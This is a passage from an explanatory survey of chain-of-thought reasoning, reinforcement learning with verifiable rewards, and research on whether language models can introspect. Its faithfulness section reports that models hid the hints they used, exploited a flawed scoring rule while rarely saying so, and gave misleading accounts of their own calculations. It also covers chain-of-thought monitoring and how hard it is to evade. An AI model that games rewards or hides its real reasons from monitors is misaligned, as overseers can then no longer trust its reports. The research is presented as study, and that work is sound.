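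During training, the network predicts each node with the correct earlier nodes already in its input, as it does with any text. To predict 61, it only has to find the connection that starts at 25. This shortcut works for every node after the first choice, so predicting those nodes doesn't teach the network to trace the path from the goal. Pre-caching doesn't help either, because the later predictions don't need anything the network could have computed earlier.

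The network is left with only the first choice from which to learn the backward search. This gives almost no guidance, because the choice doesn't improve until the network gets every step of the search right. If there were ten candidate operations for each of five steps, only one of 100,000 combinations might work. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove, under certain assumptions, that the time needed to learn such a task grows exponentially with the number of steps.

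The experiments support this. After training on 200,000 examples, the networks fitted the training data perfectly but chose an arm at random on new graphs, so with five arms they were right about 20% of the time. This happened with transformers, including a pre-trained GPT-2 Large, and with Mamba, a different architecture. When the researchers supplied a random first node, the networks nearly always followed that arm to its end, even if it led away from the goal.

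Two changes to the training helped. When the networks learned to write the path backwards from the goal, accuracy rose sharply, because each node then follows easily from the one before. The researchers also tried replacing the correct earlier nodes in the input with meaningless tokens, which removed the shortcut. Most of these networks could not fit the training data, but on some easier graphs they learned to solve new examples in the original order. So the architecture can represent the solution, and the failure came from training with the correct earlier nodes in the input.

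Haiku plans its rhymes, so the same kind of training doesn't always prevent planning. This may be because even partial plans help predict ordinary text. A rough guess that a line will end in "rabbit" makes words like "hunger" a little easier to predict, whereas tracing a path halfway back from the goal doesn't help with the first choice. The argument also applies less directly to reinforcement learning, where the model continues from its own words and has no correct answer to copy from. A model that can write before answering could also list the path backwards from the goal, so that it has already written the first node when it starts its answer.

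## Reasoning written out step by step

A chain of thought is the text a model writes before its answer, such as a path listed backwards from the goal. Once the model has written down a result, its first layer can read it at the next position. The Othello network could output only moves, so it could not pass the board from its late layers back to its early ones this way.

### What written steps make possible

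Suppose five cups stand in a row and someone gives a list of swaps:

| Instruction | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E |
| Swap positions 1 and 3 | C B A D E |
| Swap positions 2 and 5 | C E A D B |
| Swap positions 1 and 2 | E C A D B |
| Swap positions 3 and 5 | E C B D A |

A model that writes the new order after each swap only has to make one small change per line, however long the list is. A model that answers immediately has to combine all the swaps within its layers. It could combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, with each round roughly doubling the length it can handle. But it has a fixed number of layers, so it will fail on a long enough list. Counting the swaps of each kind wouldn't avoid this limit, because the result depends on their order.

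Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved a general version of this in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*. They asked what a transformer can compute if it writes a certain number of intermediate tokens for an input of length n.

| Intermediate tokens | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve (a class called TC⁰) |
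| About log n | At most slightly more, and still not whether one point can be reached from another along one-way links |
| About n | Anything a finite-state machine can do |
| Any polynomial in n, such as n² | Exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

A finite-state machine has a fixed number of states and changes state as it reads each item. The cups need 120 states, one for each possible order, so they belong in the third row. The researchers proved that written steps add this much power by showing how a transformer can imitate one step of a simple computer with each token it writes. The transformer uses attention to look up what it last stored in a given place.

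The limits on transformers without written steps depend on unproved conjectures that most complexity theorists believe. The constructions also assume idealised attention and a small change to the standard architecture. More importantly, the theorem is about what some setting of the weights could compute on inputs of any length. It doesn't show that training finds those weights or rule out a real model tracking a few swaps without writing steps. The number of steps can also become impractical, since n² steps for a 10,000-token input means writing 100 million tokens.

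*Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) describes a related result by Zhiyuan Li and colleagues. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can use a chain of thought to solve inherently serial problems that would otherwise need more layers as the problems got longer.

### From prompting to reinforcement learning

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google showed that models often reason better if the prompt contains a few worked examples. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, they put eight examples with written steps in front of each school maths problem. Accuracy for the 540-billion-parameter model PaLM rose from about 18% to 57%, with no change to its weights. Small models gained little or nothing.

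Developers now train models to write such steps. According to *Escaping the Verifier* (2025), the standard method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which works only where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. The most common algorithm, GRPO, has the model attempt each problem several times. It gives attempt i a reward r of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, then compares that reward with the group's average:

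$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If two of eight attempts are right, each right attempt scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the right attempts more probable and those in the wrong attempts less probable. Nobody has to supply or grade the steps. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used this method for R1, an open reasoning model it released in January 2025.

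### Does the training create new abilities?

A model could improve under this training by learning to solve problems that were beyond it, or by giving more often the solutions it already found occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to separate these using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem on each attempt, then

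$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

The measure can fall even as a model gets better on average, as in this invented example with two problems:

| | Chance on problem A | Chance on problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 2% | 6% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue's team found this pattern in real models. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but their base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one maths benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9% ahead after 128 attempts. The base models could solve nearly all the problems that their trained versions could. Yue and colleagues conclude that the training makes models more likely to use reasoning they already had, but narrows the range of problems they can solve.

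A model given hundreds of attempts at a maths problem may reach the right number by luck, so the researchers checked by hand the written solutions to the hardest problems that the base model had solved. They found at least one correct solution for 24 of 25 problems on a school maths benchmark and for five of six on a competition benchmark. They also found the same pattern in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

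Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, nevertheless found that lucky answers affect the comparison. When they counted an attempt only if its reasoning was also correct, the trained model stayed ahead of its base model at every k they tested, up to 1,024. They also proved that rewarding only final answers favours correct reasoning, provided that correct reasoning leads to the right answer more often than faulty reasoning does. They covered many more solutions than the hand checks did, but they used an 8-billion-parameter model to judge the reasoning, so neither side has settled the question.

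Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept the fall in pass@256 but explain it differently. A model with a one-in-eight chance of solving a problem already has a pass@256 of almost exactly 1 on that problem. Further training on it can hardly raise that score, but still concentrates the model on the solutions it already produces most often. In their run, pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between the fifth and twentieth passes through the data, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

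Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during this run, although more stopped being solvable. When the researchers trained only on problems with no successful attempts, pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's. A falling average therefore doesn't show that a model has learned nothing new. But 256 failures don't show that the base model couldn't solve a problem, since a model with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt would fail all 256 about 77% of the time.

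GRPO cannot learn from problems that really are beyond the model's reach, because if every attempt fails, every reward equals the average and every score is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, addressed this by having the model study a teacher's solutions to 20 problems at or just beyond its limit, then applying reinforcement learning, and repeating this for three rounds. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary training lowered it by 0.5 points. However, the new solutions may have come from the teacher. Yue's team had also found that a model can exceed its original limits by learning from a stronger model's written reasoning.

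### Choosing a strategy and making it reliable

It is hard to tell whether a strategy is new when nobody knows everything a model saw in training. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, avoided much of this difficulty by using arithmetic modulo 11 with made-up symbols in place of numbers. In one problem, written here in ordinary digits, the model must start with 7, add 3, add 10 and multiply by 4. Working forwards gives 10, then 9, then 3. Other problems leave out the starting number. If adding 3 and then 1 to x gives 3, the easiest way to find x is to work backwards, from 3 to 2 to 10.

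The researchers taught one model to work forwards, another to work backwards, and a third to do either at random. All three scored about 80% on problems with two to five steps. The researchers then trained each model by reinforcement learning on problems with six to nine steps. The forward model levelled off at about 60% and the backward one at about 50%, but the third reached at least 95%. It had learned which strategy suited which problem and carried out both more accurately, but the researchers saw no new strategies.

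Better accuracy on single steps can still have large effects. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a chain of steps falls exponentially with the chain's length. A model with 70% accuracy per step completes a 20-step chain about 0.08% of the time, while one with 95% accuracy completes it about 36% of the time. A model can therefore begin to solve problems that it almost never solved before without learning any new kind of step.

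Other experiments have had mixed results on how well models combine what they have learned. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) used the Countdown task, in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target, in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* Reinforcement learning helped on problems with more numbers than in training, and on problems whose solutions combined steps in unfamiliar ways. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had mastered two maths skills separately usually failed on problems that required both, and accuracy stayed near zero in most tests that needed a new strategy. Countdown uses the same few operations throughout, which may make its steps easier to recombine.

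Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, looked for changes inside a one-billion-parameter model at 13 checkpoints during training on grade-school maths. At every checkpoint, probes were about equally good at detecting arithmetic mistakes that the researchers had planted in the model's solutions. This suggests that the training did not change how the model represents such mistakes, but it is little evidence about other representations. Pass@256 rose slightly, from 94.5% to 96.9%, a difference of about three of the 128 problems tested.

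The evidence so far favours the view that this training mostly selects and strengthens what a model can already do. The controlled experiments are the most convincing because they show the selection happening. Making individual steps more reliable can still lead a model to solutions it had practically no chance of producing before. Most of these experiments used models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, so they can't rule out that training larger models for much longer produces new strategies.

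### The Illusion of Thinking

*The Illusion of Thinking*, a study from Apple by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), reported that reasoning models fail completely once problems get long enough, even though long problems are where written steps should help most. The study used four puzzles with adjustable difficulty. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The others involved swapping rows of checkers, rearranging stacks of blocks, and taking actors and their agents across a river, where no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.

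On easy puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. Reasoning models did better on harder ones, but accuracy for both kinds fell to zero as the puzzles grew. Near that point, the reasoning models began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving the models the algorithm didn't prevent the collapse in accuracy. Shojaee and colleagues conclude that the models had not developed a general ability to solve problems.

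Lawsen (2025) found that the study had wrongly marked models down for failing to solve versions of the river puzzle that have no solution, those with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. Lawsen says Claude Opus mostly wrote this reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) also criticises the use of unsolvable puzzles.

Lawsen's objection about length is weaker. At about ten tokens per move, 15 disks would take over 300,000 tokens, and the limit was 64,000. But most models' accuracy collapsed before nine disks, which needs only about 5,000 tokens. Lawsen grants this and suggests that the models chose to stop early, quoting one that wrote "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". When he asked several models for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, they nearly always succeeded, though he ran few trials. The program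 is a standard textbook exercise, so the models could have recalled it.

Small mistakes explain more of the collapse, since one wrong move ruins a solution. In *A model of errors in transformers* (2026), language models had to give the first moves of a ten-disk puzzle whose labels were in random order, so that they couldn't recite a memorised solution. Accuracy collapsed as before, and its decline fitted a mathematical model in which small random errors accumulate.

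*Lost in Context* (2026) reports results for five models from 2025, of which Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best. The last column below shows what would happen if a model had a constant 0.23% chance of error on each move.

| Disks | Fewest moves | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Constant error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 63 | 96% | 86% |
| 7 | 127 | 82% | 75% |
| 8 | 255 | 55% | 56% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 16% | 9% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% | under 0.1% |

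The fit is rough, but most of the fall can be explained without a sudden breakdown in reasoning. It is still a real limitation, since a patient person with a pencil can follow the rule for thousands of moves, and a simple program never makes a mistake.

Accumulated errors don't explain everything Apple's researchers found. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about a hundred correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi, but it failed on the river puzzle with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves. The researchers suggest that the model had seen few examples of the river puzzle. This explanation fits the earlier evidence that models do better on familiar tasks, and the uneven performance is a stronger criticism than the collapse. None of these tests included the leading models of 2026.

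### Useful steps and faithful steps

A written step is useful if the model is less likely to reach the right answer without it. It is faithful if it correctly describes what led the model to its answer. A step can have either property without the other.

Some written steps are unnecessary. In *Can Language Models Learn to Skip Steps?*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained small models on a mixture of full solutions and shorter ones that the models had produced themselves. On sums with up to three digits, Llama 2 went from 2.9 written steps to 1.5, while its accuracy fell only from 100% to 99%. It must have done the missing work without writing it out. Bangera and Gupta also changed a number in an early step of a correct solution and let the model continue. In one batch of roughly 300 altered solutions, the model recovered from the mistake and reached the right answer in about 208. In the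 rest, the mistake carried through to the answer, which shows that the model was using the written steps.

Researchers can test whether an explanation is faithful only if they know something that influenced the answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions whose correct option was always "(A)". The models then chose "(A)" more often on new questions, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their written explanations gave other reasons for the wrong option and almost never mentioned the pattern.

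Researchers at Anthropic adapted this for reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked each multiple-choice question twice, once normally and once with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. If the model switched to the suggested option, it had very probably used the hint. In these cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its chain of thought only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

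In another experiment, they trained models in settings where a flaw in the scoring rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw in over 99% of cases, but in most settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

These rates apply to hints that a model can use without writing anything down. They don't show that 75% of Claude's reasoning was false, or that it had no effect. Suppose a question about the five cups has one ambiguous instruction and a hint that cup C ends up in the middle. A model might write the order after every swap and read the ambiguous instruction in whichever way puts C in the middle. If it never mentions the hint, its chain of thought is unfaithful, but it still needed the written orders to keep track of the other cups.

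Lindsey and colleagues traced a simpler case in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The user asked for five times the cosine of a large number, rounded down, and said they had got 4. Haiku wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, which gives 4. It had got 0.8 by dividing the user's answer by 5, not by computing the cosine, so its written reasoning misrepresented where the number came from.

Written tokens can help even when they don't describe any reasoning. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman trained a small transformer to write a row of dots before its answer. It learned to solve a number puzzle that it couldn't solve when it had to answer immediately. Each dot gives the network another position where it can compute something in parallel. Unlike the written cup orders, the dots don't allow a longer series of steps, because they carry no results forward.

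A chain of thought is harder to fake when the model needs it to solve the task. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind made hidden tasks difficult enough that the models needed to write out their steps. The models then struggled to hide those steps from a monitor reading the chain, unless they had substantial help. The same year, researchers from several AI companies argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that developers should preserve this kind of oversight, but warned that it is imperfect and that further training could weaken it. Models that can do more of their reasoning without writing it down also have less need to produce a chain that a monitor can read.

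## What introspective access is and how it can be tested

Introspective access is the ability to report an internal state correctly because of that state, rather than by inferring it from visible text. Haiku gave a wrong account of its own working when it wrote that a cosine was about 0.8, and even a correct account may only imitate explanations in a model's training text. Researchers disagree about how much more "introspection" should require, and therefore about which experiments are evidence of it.

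### Four criteria

Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four criteria for a model's description of its internal state.

Accuracy means that the description is correct. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation that it adds 36 and 59 by carrying the one is inaccurate, because the circuit that Lindsey and colleagues traced works differently.

Grounding means that the description causally depends on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different description. A description can be accurate without being grounded. A transformer that describes itself as a transformer is correct, but it produces that description because developers trained it to, and a network with another design would produce the same description after the same training. Similarly, a network that does carry the one when adding might describe doing so only because textbooks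 explain addition that way.

Internality means that the state influences the description through the model's internal processing, not through text the model has already produced. Suppose a user has jailbroken a model, or got around its safety training. The model may work this out by reading its own strange earlier replies. Its report of the jailbreak is accurate and depends on what happened to it, but anyone who read the conversation could reach the same conclusion.

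Metacognitive representation means that the model represents the fact that it is in the state it reports, before or while reporting it. Lindsey imagines asking a model what it is thinking about while stimulating neurons that push it to write "love". The model begins "I am thinking about", and the stimulation makes it add "love". The sentence is true and has the right internal cause, but the model may have represented nothing about its own state until it wrote the word. In that case, it lacked a second-order representation, which is a representation of another of its own representations.

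This last criterion is the hardest to test. Lindsey asks the model whether it notices an unexpected thought, because pushing it towards the word "love" doesn't obviously make it more likely to answer "yes". He treats success on such questions only as indirect evidence. He also accepts that a model may meet the criteria for some of its states but not others.

### Reporting the temperature

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose a less demanding "lightweight" definition, under which a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links that state to the report. This definition fits philosophical accounts in which people learn about their own minds much as they learn about other people's, by interpreting behaviour.

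The definition still excludes many self-reports. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote a short poem about elephants and then described its creative process, which supposedly included reading the poem aloud several times. Comșa and Shanahan do not count this description as introspection because they think it imitates how people talk about writing.

They accept a report about temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a program picks tokens. If the network gives token i a score of zᵢ, its probability at temperature T is:

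$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose there are only two possible tokens and the better one scores 2 points higher. The program picks it 98% of the time at a temperature of 0.5, 88% at 1 and 79% at 1.5. The network computes its scores before the program applies the temperature, so it has no direct access to the setting. But the temperature affects which tokens end up in the text, and the network reads that text. At a low setting, Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote that its recent responses had been consistent and accurate, and correctly concluded that its temperature was low. (At a high setting, it denied having a temperature, in rather odd English.)

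Comșa and Shanahan call a correct report of this kind a minimal example of introspection. It doesn't meet Lindsey's criteria for introspection, because the text is the only link between the temperature and the report.

### What an outsider could work out

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object to the lightweight definition with an example. An experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. If the person then reports a fever, the report is accurate and the fever caused it, but they learned about the fever by reading the thermometer, just as a nurse would.

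Song and colleagues therefore require privileged access, which means that the process must give more reliable information about the system's internal states than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. It doesn't have to be infallible. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives hunger as an everyday example of privileged access, since people know that they are hungry without observing their own behaviour.

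To test the temperature case, Song and colleagues asked four models from OpenAI and Google to write a factual sentence, a "crazy" sentence or just a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game *World of Warcraft*). The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. They judged their own temperature no better than another model's, and did no better than chance at either.

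The effect of the wording is more informative than the comparison between models, because a comparison can't show which model has better access when all of them are guessing. Temperature might be a fair test of privileged access if the texts were longer. A model's activations contain its predictions for the next token, so a network that compared those predictions with the tokens drawn could detect that too many of the tokens were unlikely. This would be harder for another model, whose predictions differ.

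Zakharova argues in *Missing the Subject* that the lightweight account describes only self-monitoring, which many systems do without introspecting. For example, a laptop measures its processor's temperature, displays it, and slows down if the processor gets too hot. The number on the screen is accurate, and the processor's temperature caused it. Zakharova also argues that someone who introspects can't mistake another's state for their own, whereas if a model draws a conclusion about itself from text it reads, that text would support the same conclusion about any system that had written it.

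Requiring privileged access addresses the point about text but not the one about laptops. A laptop's sensor gives it better information about its processor than an outsider could get with as little effort. Song and colleagues note a similar problem with a model that has a shortcut for reading a single neuron, and suggest excluding states that are too low-level. This rules out the obvious counterexamples but doesn't explain what they lack.

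### Representing a state as one's own

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that introspection in the strong sense also needs second-order computation, meaning that the report comes from the model's representations of its other representations. This is similar to Lindsey's criterion of metacognitive representation, but Singh and colleagues doubt that existing experiments come close to showing that models do this.

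Introspective access has been compared to reflection in programming. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, for instance by subtracting 20 from a bank balance. A reflective program can also obtain a description of those values, such as that it has a variable called "balance" that contains a whole number, and act on that description. Transformers always use their activations, but the question is whether they also represent those activations, as a reflective program can represent its values.

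A report is not introspective just because it depends on the model's activations. A model that labels a film review "positive" computes the label from its activations, but nobody says that it is introspecting on its representation of sentiment. Even reliable reports about activations are not enough. A rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activation vector exceeds a certain length could detect interference very reliably without representing anything as a state of the system. To distinguish such a rule from real self-monitoring, researchers need experiments for which the two predict different results, and eventually evidence about the network's internal organisation.

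Singh and colleagues direct this argument at claims that models have a dedicated capacity to inspect their own states. They accept that an inferential account of self-knowledge is easier to satisfy. There may also be no sharp theoretical difference between responding to the world and responding to one's own states. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* gives the example of a creature trained to make a noise when it sees red, which could be responding to a red apple in front of it or to a representation of its own experience of redness.

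Second-order representation seems the right requirement for claims about self-awareness. It is less clearly needed if the question is only whether a model's reports are reliable, since a rule that detects interference is useful however it works.

### Causal bypassing

If researchers change a state and the model's report changes too, the report may still not be grounded in that state. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, point out that the intervention may change the report by a route that bypasses the state. Suppose that in the earlier experiments with hints, a model switches to the option the Stanford professor favours and writes that the professor's opinion influenced it. The report is true, and the model wouldn't have written it without the hint. But the model can read the hint in the prompt, and might have mentioned its influence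 even if the hint had played no part in the choice.

Morris and Plunkett use the term "causal bypassing" for cases where an intervention changes a model's state and also causes a true report of that state, but the report does not depend on the state. The same problem can arise when researchers train a model to have a preference and then ask about it, because the training may teach the preference and its description separately.

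Training models to report their states can make this worse. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary training on self-reports led to causal bypassing, where models rely on signals that are merely correlated with the state. They then changed the internal values and trained the model to report the changed ones, so that a signal tied only to the original value would no longer help. This made the reports more accurate, particularly on data unlike the training data.

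A state can also cause a true report without the model recognising the state. This is a worry about concept injection, in which researchers add a steering vector to a model's activations and ask whether the model notices an injected thought. Morris and Plunkett argued that a "yes" is good evidence of grounding in this case, because the concept the vector represents, such as capital letters, is unrelated to the idea of being injected.

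A commenter on their post objected that a vector for oceans might make "yes" more likely because "yes" can lead to talking about oceans. The commenter compared this to a playwright who has bet that they can work the word "aardvark" into a play. When a scientist in the play stimulates a patient's brain and asks whether they feel anything, the playwright has the patient answer "yes" so that the next line can mention an aardvark. Lindsey tried a prompt that told the model to name any concept it liked if it noticed nothing, so that "no" would also lead to naming one, and got similar results. That makes the commenter's explanation less likely, though the model could still be giving these answers in some other way that doesn't involve recognising the concept.

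### Predicting one's own behaviour

Privileged access can also be tested without directly reading or changing a model's activations. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models about their own hypothetical behaviour, such as what the second character of their answer to a prompt would be. They trained one model to predict its own behaviour and another to predict the first model's, using the same data on the first model's behaviour. If the two models had no other information to draw on, they should predict equally well on new prompts.

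Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, compared with 31.8% for GPT-4o predicting Llama's behaviour. When the researchers trained a model further to change its behaviour, its predictions shifted towards the new behaviour. Models did badly when asked about longer outputs.

A model could predict the second character of its answer by simulating itself, working out how the answer starts and reading off the character. Singh and colleagues accept that this would involve privileged access, but not that it would involve second-order computation. Lindsey would call it self-modelling, because the questions are about what the model would do in a given situation rather than its current state.

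Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, question whether the comparison between GPT-4o and Llama shows even privileged access. GPT-4o may have done worse simply because it is a different sort of model from Llama. A fairer comparison would use a nearly identical model, so Song and colleagues looked for one among 21 open models, which included versions of OLMo 2 that differed only in their random starting weights.

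They used pairs of sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are here" and "The keys to the cabinet is here". A model's preference can be measured directly from the probabilities it assigns to them:

$$\Delta_{\text{direct}} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2)$$

The researchers also asked each model questions such as which sentence was better English, and measured how strongly it preferred one answer to the other. If a model has privileged access, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match its twin's.

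On the 294 pairs that produced some disagreement, the correlation between answers and probabilities was never above 0.25. Once the researchers allowed for how similar the models were, a model's own probabilities predicted its answers no better than another model's did. The result was the same when models had to choose the more likely next word, even in random strings of words, where there was no correct answer to make the models agree. The models answered the grammar questions well above chance, so failing to understand the questions can't be the whole explanation.

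This is fairly strong evidence against privileged access to these probabilities, but *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) stresses that it is still a null result. That paper suggests that questions test something like comprehension while probabilities test production. If so, the two could differ for reasons that have little to do with other internal states. The correlations are also so low that a small self-advantage would be hard to see. Song and colleagues acknowledge that larger commercial models might do better, and they did not train their models in self-prediction.

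*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) reports a positive result without such training. In one task, a model predicts a particular word of a response it has yet to write. In another, it predicts, without written reasoning, which side of an ethical dilemma it would take after reasoning about it. Models generally predicted their own responses better than other models did (p = 0.021). But the comparison used an average over other models rather than closely similar models, so the objection about similarity applies here too.

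Other tests examine more directly whether models can report on their activations. In an experiment by Li Ji-An and colleagues, a model sees sentences such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried", each with a label computed from the model's own activations, and has to label new sentences. Models can do this, but Singh and colleagues found two reasons to doubt that it requires introspection. Classifiers given only the input embeddings, from before the first layer, did as well as the model. And when the researchers replaced the direction used to compute the labels with an arbitrary one, unrelated to the meaning of the sentences, the model did little better than if it had always given the more common label.

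The classifier result is more damaging than the failure to report the activity of an arbitrary set of neurons. A person couldn't do that either, so failing at it is compatible with access to more meaningful states. Singh and colleagues found the same weakness in a test that asks models how strongly their own knowledge competes with a false claim in the prompt, such as that the capital of France is Rome. On one version, Gemma 3 27B was right 48% of the time, while a classifier that saw only the two key terms in each claim, such as "France" and "Rome", was right 57% of the time.

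These label tests also show why internality and privileged access are different requirements. A model that labels a new sentence isn't relying on anything it wrote earlier, so it satisfies internality. But it may be using only information that an outsider could get from the sentence, in which case it doesn't show privileged access.

### Confidence is not introspection

A model that knows when it is likely to be wrong seems to know something about itself. The usual measure is calibration. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right:

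$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = c) = c$$

If a model is calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. But a model that gets 70 out of 100 questions right and reports 70% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, even though its reports don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

A model could be more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones just by judging how hard the questions are. Questions about obscure rivers are harder than questions about capital cities, and another model could lower its confidence on the same ones. Singh and colleagues note that confidence can track accuracy through first-order evidence like this, without the model representing its own state. People do something similar when they judge how well they will remember something by how familiar it feels.

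The older results that Lindsey reviews are consistent with this. In 2022, researchers found that larger models assigned reasonably well-calibrated probabilities to answers when the options were in the right format. Others trained GPT-3 to state its confidence in words, and it remained moderately well calibrated on different kinds of question.

Lindsey and colleagues found in 2025 that the circuit a model uses to judge whether it knows a person or thing appears to be separate from the circuits that retrieve information about it. So a model can correctly judge that it knows something without examining what it can retrieve. It could also recognise a name but have no relevant fact stored.

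A model's confidence would be better evidence of introspective access if it predicted the model's mistakes more accurately than a nearly identical model could from the same questions and answers. It should also change when researchers alter the state it is supposed to reflect. Binder and colleagues moved toward such a test by checking the calibration of models' predictions about themselves, but their comparison between models has the similarity problem described above.

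### What each test can establish

Concept injection can meet more of the criteria than the other tests. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, credit it with demonstrating privileged access. Both helped write the definition that requires such access. The entries below describe what each test could establish if a model passed it.

| Test | Accuracy | Grounding | Internality | Privileged access | Second-order representation |
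|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing a model's explanation with its traced circuit | Yes | Only if changing the circuit changes the explanation | No | No | No |
| Reporting the temperature | Yes | Yes | Only if the model beats an outside reader | Only if the model beats an outside reader | No |
| Predicting its own behaviour | Yes | Partly, if predictions follow a change in behaviour | Yes | Only in comparison with a near-twin | No |
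| Matching answers about language to its own probabilities | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, in comparison with a near-twin | No |
| Labelling sentences by its own activations | Yes | No | Yes | Only if the input doesn't give away the label | No |
| Stating its confidence in an answer | Yes | No | Only if it can't judge from its earlier text | Only in comparison with a near-twin | No |
| Detecting an injected concept | Yes | Yes, if researchers rule out causal bypassing | Yes, if the report comes before the concept affects the text | Yes | Indirectly at most |

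## Reports about learned preferences and behaviour

A model's account of itself is easier to check if researchers have set the right answer in advance. They can train a model on choices that follow an unstated rule, then ask it for the rule in a new conversation. Because that conversation contains none of the model's earlier choices, the model can't infer the rule from its own text, the way Gemini inferred its temperature.

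Jan Betley and colleagues used this design in *Tell me about yourself* (2025). They trained models on examples of a habit, such as choosing a gamble over a smaller but certain reward, and found that the models could describe the habit without being trained to do so. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025), Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues repeated three of these experiments on open models. One model learned to gamble, another to write insecure code, and a third to play a game in which it had to get the user to say a particular word, such as "ring", without saying it first. The researchers then asked the models simple questions, such as whether they preferred risk or safety.

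The researchers trained only an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a network whose own weights stay fixed. They used the simplest kind, which changes a layer's output by

$$\Delta h = \alpha\, B\,(A x)$$

Here x is the input to that part of the layer, A is a row of numbers and B is a column. Ax is therefore a single number, and the adapter can only add a multiple of one fixed vector, B. Even so, the models described their habit correctly in 100% of answers about risk, 85% of answers about code, and 66% and 56% of answers about the two secret words tested. A single steering vector, optimised only to make the training examples more probable, did about as well.

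That suggests the vector may simply push the model towards anything to do with risk, which would make it both choose the gamble and answer "risk" when asked what it prefers. The answer would be true, but the model need not have represented anything about itself. The vectors for gambling and for insecure code were also nearly unrelated, and using one in place of the other produced a correct self-description only 10% to 22% of the time. These experiments did not show that the models had a general ability to inspect their habits.

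### Reporting numerical weights

A model is less likely to produce five numbers by loose association than the single word "risk". Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters, each with one kind of decision to make. Macbeth, for instance, chose between flats that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. For each attribute, the researchers drew a random weight between −100 and 100, and the character always chose the option with the higher weighted total. The training data included 50 choices per character but not the weights.

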